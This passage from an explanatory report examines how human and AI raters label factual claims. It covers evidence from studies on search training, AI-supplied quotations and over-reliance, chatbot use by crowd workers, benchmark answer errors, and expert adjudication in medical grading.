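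The trial found no sign that either kind of training backfired. This doesn't contradict Aslett and colleagues, because teaching people how to search is different from merely telling them to search. Lateral reading mainly reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while claim searching increased trust in trustworthy ones. Lateral reading therefore looks like the better lesson for raters who may meet data voids, where the main danger is believing a bad source.

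Raters also need a reason to use what they have learned. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) tests an infographic on reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared, and reports that incentives made people better at spotting images with misleading captions. An employer can provide both training and incentives more easily than a public media-literacy campaign can. But a bonus for accuracy will have little effect if raters still have only half a minute per claim.

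### Machine-written pages and AI summaries

Aslett and colleagues finished their experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before Google put AI-written summaries above some of its results. They warned that changes in search engines and the web might alter their findings.

Machine-written text could make data voids worse. Someone who wants a false story to look well supported can now publish dozens of differently worded versions in an afternoon, instead of having to persuade other sites to copy it. The different wording would also make it harder for a rater to notice that the pages have a common origin.

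AI summaries of search results could make labels better or worse. A summary that draws on the whole results page might bring up a reliable site the rater would never have scrolled down to. But in a data void, the summary would have only poor sources to work from, and its fluent prose could hide how poor they are. A developer can measure the effect by randomly hiding the summaries from some raters and comparing the two groups' labels on claims already known to be true or false. The test should include some recent, obscure falsehoods, because both groups are likely to do well on well-documented facts.

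## Is evidence gathered by someone else as good as one's own search?

Searching is the slow part of making an informed label. When eight raters check the same claim, they all look for much the same pages, so a developer could save time by having one rater or an AI system search and sharing the results with everyone. But every label would then depend on one searcher's choice of evidence. If an AI system chose the evidence, raters may also see its verdict and simply adopt it.

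### Links that other raters found

In the 374-article experiment, one group of raters did not search for evidence themselves, but judged each article after reading links that the raters who searched had submitted as their best evidence. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* reports that this group agreed with each other more than raters in the other groups did. The intraclass correlation was 0.42 for raters who did no research, 0.46 for those who searched and 0.51 for those who read the shared links.

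Raters who read the shared links agreed with each other more, but this did not bring their panels' ratings closer to the journalists'. A panel of about 15 raters who had searched for themselves predicted another journalist's ratings as well as three journalists did, but a panel of 54 raters who had read the shared links did not.

Correlated errors can explain both results, because a misleading page among the shared links reaches every rater.

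The earlier formula for averaging raters gives a rough idea of how much the overlap limits a panel. A single rater who had searched correlated with a journalist at 0.52, so a very large panel of such raters could reach about 0.52 / √0.46 = 0.77. For a panel of shared-link readers to reach the same ceiling, each reader would need to correlate with a journalist at 0.77 × √0.51 = 0.55, which means reading the links would have to improve each rater more than searching does.

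The uneven entry stage could also explain why the searchers matched the journalists more closely. But the raters who read the shared links agreed with each other more than the searchers did, which would be unusual if they were less capable.

The overlap matters less when a developer buys only one or two labels per item, as with the shared page in the earlier invented example. That may be why supplied search results did nearly as well as a personal search in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, which compared individual ratings. A developer with larger panels could collect a dozen links per item and show each rater a different few. This would save most of the searching time and keep some of the variety, but it needs testing.

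### An AI system that searches and quotes

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI system's research a rater should see. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

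The AI system was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. In one example from the paper, the system found a page that gives an adult's daily vitamin C requirement as 40 mg and another that puts the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries at 58.8 mg, and concluded that strawberries are a good source.

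The team ran the system 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The system's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.75. The measure worked fairly well, in that the system was right more often when its confidence was higher.

The raters were crowd workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and all of them could search the web. The study therefore shows what supplied evidence adds to a rater's own search, whereas in the 374-article experiment supplied evidence replaced that search. Without help, individual raters judged 75.1 per cent of the sentences correctly. Majority votes were correct for 80.6 per cent according to the body of the paper, or 84.7 per cent according to its appendix. The AI system was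 correct for 87.7 per cent.

People did better than the system only on sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the system was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The team then ran ten further experiments on the less certain sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the system's output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

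| What raters saw | System's verdict right | System's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the system | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. Unaided accuracy is 69.3 per cent in a chart in the paper but 67.3 per cent in the appendix, so the gain from quotations is either four points or six. The 67.3 per cent is probably correct, because it fits the breakdown in the table.

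Quotations helped raters when the system's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the system could find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdicts did best when the system was right, but did worse than people who had no help when it was wrong.

Neither warnings nor money prevented this over-reliance. The team told raters that the system made mistakes, put a caution at the top of the display and marked each verdict as possibly incorrect. In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their labels right, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still accepted too many wrong verdicts.

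Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, with accuracy at 68.7 per cent, so selecting the relevant lines seems to have been what helped. The team also tried a simple form of debate, which Nakano and colleagues had proposed to counter one-sided references. Raters saw one full output arguing for "accurate" and another arguing for "inaccurate". They no longer over-relied on the system, but their accuracy was 64.9 per cent, slightly below that of people with no help. This was a weak version of debate, because the team had not trained the system to argue both sides. The display was also about twice as long as any other, and some raters may have ignored it.

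Raters took longer over each sentence with any of the displays than without one, perhaps because they read the display and then searched anyway. A developer who wants supplied evidence to replace searching would have to say so in the instructions. This study didn't test such an instruction.

### Passages or explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found a similar trade-off in a smaller experiment. They used 200 claims, half of them false, that crowd workers had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. Eighty participants, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims apiece. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages that a retrieval program had picked. Others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had generated from the same ten passages. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer for 78 per cent of the claims.

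| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people scored 74 per cent with explanations, 73 with passages and 59 with only the claim. Explanations were faster to use, taking about one minute per claim compared with about two and a half for passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanations did much worse than people who read the passages.

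Showing people both the passages and the explanations did not clearly help. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with passages alone, and still accepted many of the wrong explanations. The groups were small, so the difference between 43 and 54 per cent could be due to chance.

When participants who had only an explanation rejected a wrong one, the reason they gave most often in their comments was that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. Newer models probably make such obvious mistakes less often, so raters would have fewer clues in the text and would need the sources more.

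Whether an AI's verdict helps on average depends on how often it is right. Let p be the share of claims that the AI gets right. On the figures from Si and colleagues, people would correctly judge about 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) of claims with explanations and 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p) with passages. These are equal when p is about 0.70. The same calculation on the DeepMind figures, with quotations in place of passages, gives a break-even point of about 0.74. GPT-3.5 was slightly above the break-even point, and the two kinds of help worked nearly equally well. The DeepMind system was well below it on the 280 doubtful sentences, and quotations alone worked better.

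Showing raters the AI's verdict remains risky even when the AI is usually right. If it were right 95 per cent of the time and raters behaved as before, they would be 84 per cent accurate with explanations and 78 per cent accurate with passages. But a developer who accepted the AI's answers without any raters would get 95 per cent accuracy. The only reason to pay raters at that point is to catch the 5 per cent of answers that are wrong, and on those claims raters are right 35 per cent of the time with explanations and 54 per cent with passages.

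### Sending people only the doubtful items

Jain and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. They had the system label the 1,638 sentences it was more confident about and used a majority vote of raters to label the other 280.

| Who labelled | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI system alone | 87.7% |
| The system, with unaided raters on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The system, with raters who saw quotations on the doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

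The gains look small because people handled only 280 sentences, 15 per cent of the whole set. Unaided raters labelled about 30 more of these correctly than the system did, or 1.6 per cent of the whole set. With quotations, majority votes were right 84.5 per cent of the time. That was about 67 more correct labels than the system produced, or 3.5 per cent of the whole set.

By the same arithmetic, the system also mislabelled about 125 of the sentences it kept, so perfect human labels on the other 280 would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5 per cent. A model trained on such labels would learn the system's confident mistakes, which no rater would have seen. Having people check a random sample of the sentences the system was confident about would at least show what kinds of mistakes it makes there.

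The team chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences it reported results on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Other cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the system alone, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62, but it may be smaller on new sentences.

### What practice does to the benefit

The raters behind the 91.3 per cent figure may also have had more practice. The team opened that experiment to people who had taken part in earlier ones, while the 89.3 per cent figure came from the first experiment. Some of the two-point difference could therefore be due to experience rather than the quotations.

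A later round with the same pool of raters suggests that experience mattered a lot. Individual raters working unaided now averaged 82.7 per cent accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1 per cent. On the 280 doubtful sentences they averaged 74.1 per cent, about what raters in the earlier round had achieved with quotations. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and the system's confidence, reduced it to 70.0 per cent on these sentences.

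When the team again gave people only the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3 per cent with unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with quotations. At face value, these figures suggest that practice explains about half of the two points that quotations had seemed to add. It may explain more, because the later votes combined fewer ratings per sentence. The improvement may also reflect who came back, since people who are good at a task may be more willing to repeat it.

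Supplied quotations therefore look most useful for new raters. A company whose raters leave after a few weeks might benefit from the quotations indefinitely, while one with experienced raters might gain more from keeping them. In either case, a display that passes a test could be doing harm months later, and the developer would have to repeat the comparison with unaided raters to find out.

### Raters who ask a chatbot anyway

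Some raters get help that the developer did not plan. In June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and recorded whether workers pasted text into the form. They estimated that AI had helped to write 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 summaries. The program classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, which suggests that it rarely misclassified human writing.

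*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports a similar test with 168 workers on Prolific that July. Its estimates of large language model use were between 33 and 35 per cent.

The most direct count to date is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched these by time to 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of the submissions. About 68 per cent of the workers had used it for a study at least once, but 5 per cent of them accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

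The two sets of figures are compatible. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, and a chatbot can do it easily, but many research studies ask about opinions or habits, where a chatbot saves little effort. Checking the facts in a 500-word answer is more like summarising. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI use in longer and better-paid tasks, and they could not see workers' use of other chatbots. The rate among people who label data for AI companies could therefore be well above 1 per cent.

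Developers would have trouble noticing that raters had used AI. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most labels take. Researchers paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, and for all 60 in which the instructions were known to forbid AI and the researcher had decided on payment.

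Even a few such raters can make a panel less independent. Suppose five raters each have a 70 per cent chance of labelling a claim correctly and the majority decides. If they work separately, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If two of them instead copy the same chatbot, the majority will be right 97 per cent of the time when the chatbot is right, but only 34 per cent of the time when it is wrong, because the other three must then all be right to outvote it.

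If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, the panel's overall accuracy rises to 91 per cent, but the panel's mistakes now fall mostly on claims that the chatbot gets wrong. The higher accuracy doesn't make up for this if a developer bought the labels to find out where chatbots go wrong, particularly if the raters consulted the model being tested or a closely related one. Raters would also agree with each other more often, and because agreement is the usual quality check, the labels would look better.

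The danger depends heavily on what share of labels comes from chatbots. If a third of labels did, as in the summary experiments, more than half of five-person panels would include at least two chatbot labels. If the share were 1 per cent and chatbot use were spread evenly among workers, about one panel in a thousand would include that many. But use is uneven, and one heavy user who labels thousands of items can affect a whole project.

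There is little direct evidence on how similar the copied answers are. Veselovsky and colleagues could identify ChatGPT's summaries with 97 per cent accuracy, even for abstracts their program had never seen, and they attributed this partly to the summaries' lack of variety. But that finding concerns wording, and people who ask a chatbot different questions may get different facts.

Researchers could look for copying by including some claims that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. If several raters make the same unusual mistake, they probably used the same source. Because a small group of raters accounts for most cases of copying, checking each rater's answers across many items should also reveal more than checking any single answer.

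### AI systems as raters

An AI system that can search well enough to help a rater can also do the rating. Wei and colleagues published an early example in 2024, the Search Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). It split a long answer into single facts, rewrote each fact to make sense on its own, checked whether the fact was relevant, and used web searches to decide whether it was supported. They reported that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert human raters.

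In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) adapted SAFE's method to choose the better of two answers. To get reference labels, they had a small OpenAI model write two long factual answers to each question, then added errors to one and counted the other as better. As with other planted errors, the labels don't depend on anyone's search but probably favour raters who search.

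Three non-experts labelled each pair. They called 18 per cent of the pairs a tie, and when they chose a winner, they were right 76.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, when simply told to pick the better answer, was right 63 per cent of the time without search and 81 per cent with it. With more detailed instructions, which included writing its own answer first, it was right 78 per cent of the time without search and 80 per cent with it. Better instructions alone improved accuracy almost as much as search did, so a developer who compared a searching AI only with the simple version would overestimate the benefit of search.

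AI raters can also share the faults of the systems they rate. Findeis and colleagues gave several raters pairs of programs, each with one correct solution and one failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the raters chose the correct program only 26 to 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the raters favoured text resembling their own. Running the programs largely corrected this, and one rater's score rose from 38 to 72 per cent.

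The DeepMind results are a stronger challenge to using human raters for factual labels, because the sentences came from ordinary use of Gemini and the raters could search. Even after practice, the raters' majority votes were right 85.8 per cent of the time on the full set, compared with 87.7 per cent for the system. That system used a model from 2024, and current models are much stronger. People probably now do better than the system on fewer sentences, and those may be of a different kind.

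*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human raters by replacing one person on a panel with a language model, measuring how much the panel's agreement changed, and repeating this for each person. The model was statistically equivalent to a human rater for film ratings, but the study could not establish equivalence for judgements about the truth of political statements from PolitiFact. This doesn't show that the model was worse, since a rater who is right when the others are wrong also lowers agreement. But a developer can't assume that a model equivalent to a human rater on matters of taste will also be equivalent when judging facts.

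An AI rater that searches can also fall into a data void. The system that Findeis and colleagues built relies on the language model to assess which search results are reliable and does not check the websites separately. The DeepMind system looked for reputable evidence, but its confidence score came from repeated runs of a single model. If low-quality sites have copied a false story from each other, most of the runs may find it and treat it as true. The score would then be high, and the system would keep the sentence instead of passing it to a person.

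## When can a search not stand in for expertise?

Raters who search in a data void make mistakes because good evidence is missing. On some specialist questions the evidence exists, but even capable people with plenty of time can't work out the correct label from it.

### Half an hour per question

In 2023 Rein, Hou and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held a PhD or were studying for one wrote questions in their own field. Another expert in the field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a further expert answered the new version. Three non-experts then tried it. Each was an expert in another field, so a physicist might get a question on organic chemistry. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.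 By the earlier estimate, that is about sixty times as long as a Gemini rater has per claim under the 15-minute timer.

The experts were right 65 per cent of the time and the non-experts 34 per cent, when blind guessing would score 25. Suppose people know some of the answers and guess at the rest. The share they know, k, then satisfies

k + (1 − k)/4 = score,

which makes k about 53 per cent for the experts and 12 per cent for the non-experts. Some of the experts' errors were slips. Leaving out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards, their score was 74 per cent.

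The study's design partly explains the size of the gap. Rein and colleagues paid writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong, so the result shows that such questions exist, but not how often they come up in a chatbot's ordinary work. All the non-experts could search the web, so it is also unclear how much searching helped them.

Leading AI models have since reached or exceeded human level on GPQA, according to Scale Labs' web page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a newer and harder test. That doesn't help a human rater check such answers. If anything, it makes the problem more common, because chatbots now give more answers that only a specialist can judge.

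### What the searcher still has to do

The invented heart drug from earlier helps explain why half an hour may not be enough. The chatbot quoted the 20 mg dose from an old leaflet for a 78-year-old, but a later notice had cut the dose to 10 mg, and patients with weak kidneys need 5 mg.

A rater will probably search for the drug's name and "starting dose". This may bring up the leaflet and the notice, but the 5 mg dose could be on a page about prescribing for kidney disease. To find that page, the rater has to mention kidneys in the search, and only someone who already suspects that kidney function matters will do so.

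The rater must then decide which source applies. The leaflet and the notice both look official, and both were correct when they came out. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this difficulty from Humanity's Last Exam. The question concerned a way of speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say what share of the drafts should be accepted if the same model plays both roles. The official answer was "less than 1", because computer chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently. The right answer is exactly 1, because the question was about the method, not the hardware. A rater who looked this up could find accurate pages about the chips and approve the wrong answer.

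Some relevant conditions are not mentioned in the item. Neither the 78-year-old nor the chatbot mentioned kidneys, and a rater can't learn from a search engine that the question lacks something. A cardiologist notices the omission because a kidney test normally comes before the prescription.

Finally, the rater has to reason from the sources to a verdict. In a chemistry question that Zhai and colleagues corrected, three copies of a protein and three lipid (fat) molecules together weigh 101,553 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). Once the rater knows the protein's mass, they can subtract the three copies and divide the remainder by three to get 1,501 daltons per lipid, which matches cardiolipin. A reference table can confirm the match, but the rater has to know which calculation to do before looking it up.

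Small weaknesses at each step add up. If a rater gets each of the four steps right 80 per cent of the time, and success at one doesn't affect the others, the rater completes all four only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41 per cent

of the time. An expert who manages 95 per cent at each step completes them 81 per cent of the time. Giving the first rater a perfect set of search terms removes one step and raises the 41 per cent only to 51. These figures are invented, but they suggest why better search results alone may not close the gap.

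Expertise also matters for labels that don't depend on a fact. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between raters, gives the example of legal text, where specialists can apply legal concepts consistently and resolve ambiguities that other people may misread. A rater can quickly look up the definition of "consideration" in contract law but still be unable to tell whether a particular promise qualifies.

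### Experts who don't check

Experts need sources too. The original version of the cardiolipin question used the wrong molecular masses, so the calculation couldn't work. Its writer evidently knew what kind of reasoning to test, but a reference table would have prevented the error.

Humanity's Last Exam contained many such errors, even though nearly 1,000 specialists had contributed questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which built the test, offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading AI models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions, but they did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

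In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific papers, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse used one of these systems, Crow, together with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about half. The other 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers in its title.

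Ríos links the errors to the rule that the leading models had to get a question wrong. Scale Labs received more than 70,000 submissions, of which 13,000 met this rule and went to reviewers. Suppose 5 per cent of the 70,000, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. Nearly all of these would meet the rule, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. They would then make up about 27 per cent of the questions that reached the reviewers. A developer who keeps only the items on which a model disagrees with the reference label will collect wrong labels in the same way.

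The test's makers, Phan and colleagues, ran their own checks and found fewer errors than FutureHouse did. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the official answers across the whole test, and with about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer, so the counting rule explains much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's.

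When reviewers disagree, neither following the majority nor deferring to a lone dissenter is obviously right. The dissenter may be mistaken, but Phan and colleagues point out that one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that settles the matter, in which case a majority vote would discard the best-informed opinion unless the reviewers conferred.

They also object that a literature search is a poor test of knowledge that researchers gain from hands-on work. This is a good reason not to reject an answer merely because no paper supports it. The objection is weaker when a paper contradicts the answer, but somebody still has to judge whether the paper and the question concern the same conditions. FutureHouse therefore needed experts as well as its search agent.

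### Repairing the test

Several cleaner versions now exist. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted chemistry and biology questions. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, which it has corrected over the past year using internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Scale Labs announced the latest release of HLE-Rolling on 17 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists another refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge.

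Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba published the most detailed account of repairing a set of questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its official answer and the reasoning behind it. AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged and 1,143 passed after revision. Many revisions fixed notation or the written reasoning, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

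On the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, the tested models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the correction. Some of that gain could come from the method, because if AI models help to find the errors, the corrections may favour answers that models already tend to give.

The remaining 689 questions stayed unresolved. Some needed an authoritative source or a specialist that the team didn't have, and on others the experts disagreed. The team labelled each question with the kind of expertise it required. A labelling company could do the same with its difficult items, since a label such as "needs a kidney specialist" would be more useful than a generalist's guess.

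Experts also make mistakes when they check long AI-written reports under time pressure. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists who had each published first-author research in the area they would judge. Each specialist proposed questions, AI systems wrote six reports on them, and the specialist chose the three they felt most confident about. They then labelled 40 claims per report, knowing that their full pay depended on hidden tests. On claims with known answers, they were right only 60.8 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked important and risky claims, so the specialists would presumably do better on an ordinary sample. But their qualifications and the financial incentive were not enough to make their labels reliable, and a developer who used them as reference labels would mark many correct answers wrong.

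### Medical questions with something missing

MedQA, a widely used set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, has fewer errors. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), at least three American physicians reviewed every question in the MedQA test set. They answered each question before seeing the official answer. This order matters because someone who has read the official answer may find reasons to agree with it.

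| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Missing information, such as a figure or lab result | 3.8% |
| Probably the wrong official answer | 2.9% |
| More than one correct answer | 0.7% |

Together these make 7.4 per cent, but the total depends on how many physicians must agree to exclude a question. Saab and colleagues simulated panels of three physicians and required all three to agree for the figures above. When they required only two, they excluded up to 20.9 per cent. The strict rule gives greater confidence in each exclusion, while the looser one probably removes more bad questions but also more good ones.

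Expertise helps a rater notice that a test result is missing, though neither expertise nor a search can supply it. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a practising physician's review of samples from MedQA and three other medical question sets. The physician marked one MedQA item as impossible to answer because it depended on a missing electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A layperson could search for the patient's symptoms, find a condition that fits, and choose it with some confidence. Under a rule against skipping specialist items, such as the one for Gemini's raters, that guess may enter the data as if it were an informed label.

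### Separating knowledge from access

To find out how much of an expert's advantage comes from expertise and how much from searching, an experiment needs four groups: experts and non-experts, each with and without the web. The table gives two invented outcomes, as percentages of correct labels.

| | From memory | With a search |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A: experts | 66 | 70 |
| Outcome A: non-experts | 30 | 35 |
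| Outcome B: experts | 45 | 70 |
| Outcome B: non-experts | 30 | 35 |

A study that let everyone search would give the same result in both outcomes, 70 for experts and 35 for non-experts, even though the two call for different decisions. In outcome A, experts can work from memory and lose only four points. In outcome B, experts without time to search lose 25 points, which wastes most of the money spent on hiring them. Searching adds only five points for non-experts in either outcome.

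No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested both experts and non-experts with and without access to search, although one may exist in a field such as law or medicine under another description. The closest is *Why They Link* (2026), in which people judged why someone had put a link in a social media post. It compared crowd workers with experts, and separately compared posts shown with and without the surrounding conversation, which helped. The crowd workers agreed closely with the experts, at 0.79 after correcting for chance, so the task probably required little specialist knowledge. Nobody had to search, and the study didn't test whether context helped experts more than it helped crowd workers.

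Saab and colleagues' medical AI model, Med-Gemini, scored 87.2 per cent on MedQA without web search and 91.1 per cent with repeated searches. But a model with that much medical knowledge can already choose useful searches, so the gain is weak evidence of how much searching would help laypeople.

Humanity's Last Exam used a similar comparison to remove easy questions. According to Scale Labs, its team flagged any question that a model got right with search tools but wrong without them, then checked by hand whether the answer was easy to find. A developer could sort labelling tasks this way and give the searchable ones to generalists. The manual check would be essential, because a model may combine what it finds with knowledge that a generalist lacks.

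The missing experiment would not be hard to run. As in GPQA, experts from other fields could serve as the non-experts. Chemists and physicists would each label both chemistry and physics answers, acting as experts in their own field and non-experts in the other. This would remove much of the difference in general ability between the two groups. Researchers would randomly choose which items each person could search for and give them enough time to search. They should draw the items from ordinary chatbot answers, including easy ones, instead of selecting questions that non-experts get wrong.

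## What happens to labels when raters confer?

When raters disagree about an item, a developer needs a way to settle on one label. The cheapest is a majority vote among raters who worked separately. The alternative is *adjudication*, in which raters who disagree see each other's reasons and rate again until they agree or a senior expert decides. The Gemini raters at GlobalLogic do something similar in their meetings. Medical grading gives the most direct evidence on whether conferring improves labels, because researchers there often keep the labels from before and after the discussion.

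### Three specialists and 1,813 photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists separately grade 1,813 usable photographs. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until all three gave the same grade.

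The majority vote matched the adjudicated grade on about 94 per cent of the photographs. The researchers measured agreement by *weighted kappa*, which allows for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones. Each mismatch costs the square of the number of steps between the two grades, so confusing "none" with "mild" costs 1 and confusing "none" with "moderate" costs 4. Here 86 photographs differed by one step and 27 by two, which comes to 86 + (27 × 4) = 194. If the same grades had fallen on the photographs at random, the total would have been about 2,270. Weighted kappa is therefore

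1 − 194/2,270 = 0.91,

where 1 is perfect agreement.

That kappa looks reassuring mainly because most of the photographs showed healthy eyes, which are easy to agree on. The specialists finally graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse, and the majority vote had missed 25 of them, or 11.9 per cent. It had also graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. Of the 113 grades that changed, 97 became more severe, so voting had mostly erred by missing disease, which a developer could not have told from kappa alone.

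Krause and colleagues also showed that the choice of labels can mislead a developer about how well a model performs. They scored a model that detects the disease by the chance that it ranks a random diseased photograph above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the model's score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but hardly changed it against the majority vote. The earliest signs of disease are tiny, and the majority vote had missed nearly half of the mild cases, so a model's correct detections would often have counted as errors.

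Adjudication is expensive, and the team adjudicated only 3,737 photographs for development, 0.22 per cent of the total. They used these to choose the model's settings rather than to train it. The finished model scored 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, up from 0.942 for an earlier version. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to the adjudicated set, but they also changed the training data, the image resolution and the model's design, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from adjudication.

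### Disagreements that survive discussion

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, allowed raters to remain in disagreement, whereas the eye specialists had to agree in the end. They gave overnight recordings of twelve patients' brain waves, eye movements and other signals to 36 sleep technologists, three per recording. Each technologist assigned every 30-second window to one of five stages of sleep or waking. Technologists scoring the same recording disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows. They then took turns to review the disputed windows, anonymously and in writing, and had to cite a rule from the official guidelines for each decision. After each had taken one turn, 2,876 disputes were resolved and 1,667 (37 per cent) remained.

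Some disagreements came from differences in display settings. Technologists who had magnified the signals differently were more likely to disagree at first, but no more likely to keep disagreeing. Using different frequency filters, which hide parts of the signal, made disputes more common and more persistent. In the study's pilot meetings, changing the display settings sometimes produced agreement before anyone had made an argument.

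The best predictor of a lasting dispute was whether the technologists had cited different features of the signal. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the odds of a dispute persisting were about 170 times as high if only some of the technologists cited slow brain waves. This figure is less informative than it looks because slow waves define the deepest stage of sleep, so people who disagree about whether a window shows deep sleep will usually also differ over whether to cite them. Developers can still use the finding to identify which rule in the guidelines needs work. Disputes over large body movements were easier than average to resolve.

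Raters also found it harder to settle on labels for windows in which the signal changed partway through and for recordings from patients with Parkinson's disease. A window that begins in one stage and ends in another may have no obviously correct label.

The discussions changed figures that doctors use. The measured share of the night spent in REM sleep, which helps doctors assess several brain diseases, fell on average, with changes ranging from −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points. The technologists trusted the revised results more than their first attempts, but nobody could independently check which were more accurate.

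In a smaller study of the same task, *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists meet in person to discuss 30 disputed windows. The technologists could declare a window irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30. One technologist's original labels matched the final ones no better than chance (a kappa of 0.02), while the other two had kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. That person had either made most of the mistakes or conceded most often.

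The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The people who met in person had no time limit and discussed different windows. But the gap between 63 and 100 per cent agreement is a reason to suspect that people in the same room sometimes agree for the sake of agreeing.

### Corrections and concessions

Conferring improves a label when one rater notices something the others missed. After the eye study, a retina specialist examined 193 photographs whose adjudicated grade differed from the one a separate panel of three ophthalmologists had voted for. In 36 per cent, the panel had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20 per cent, the dispute was over marks such as dust on the camera lens, which can look like disease. A colleague can settle either kind of dispute by pointing at the spot. More votes may not help with the dust, because it appears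 in the same place in photograph after photograph and can fool most raters each time.

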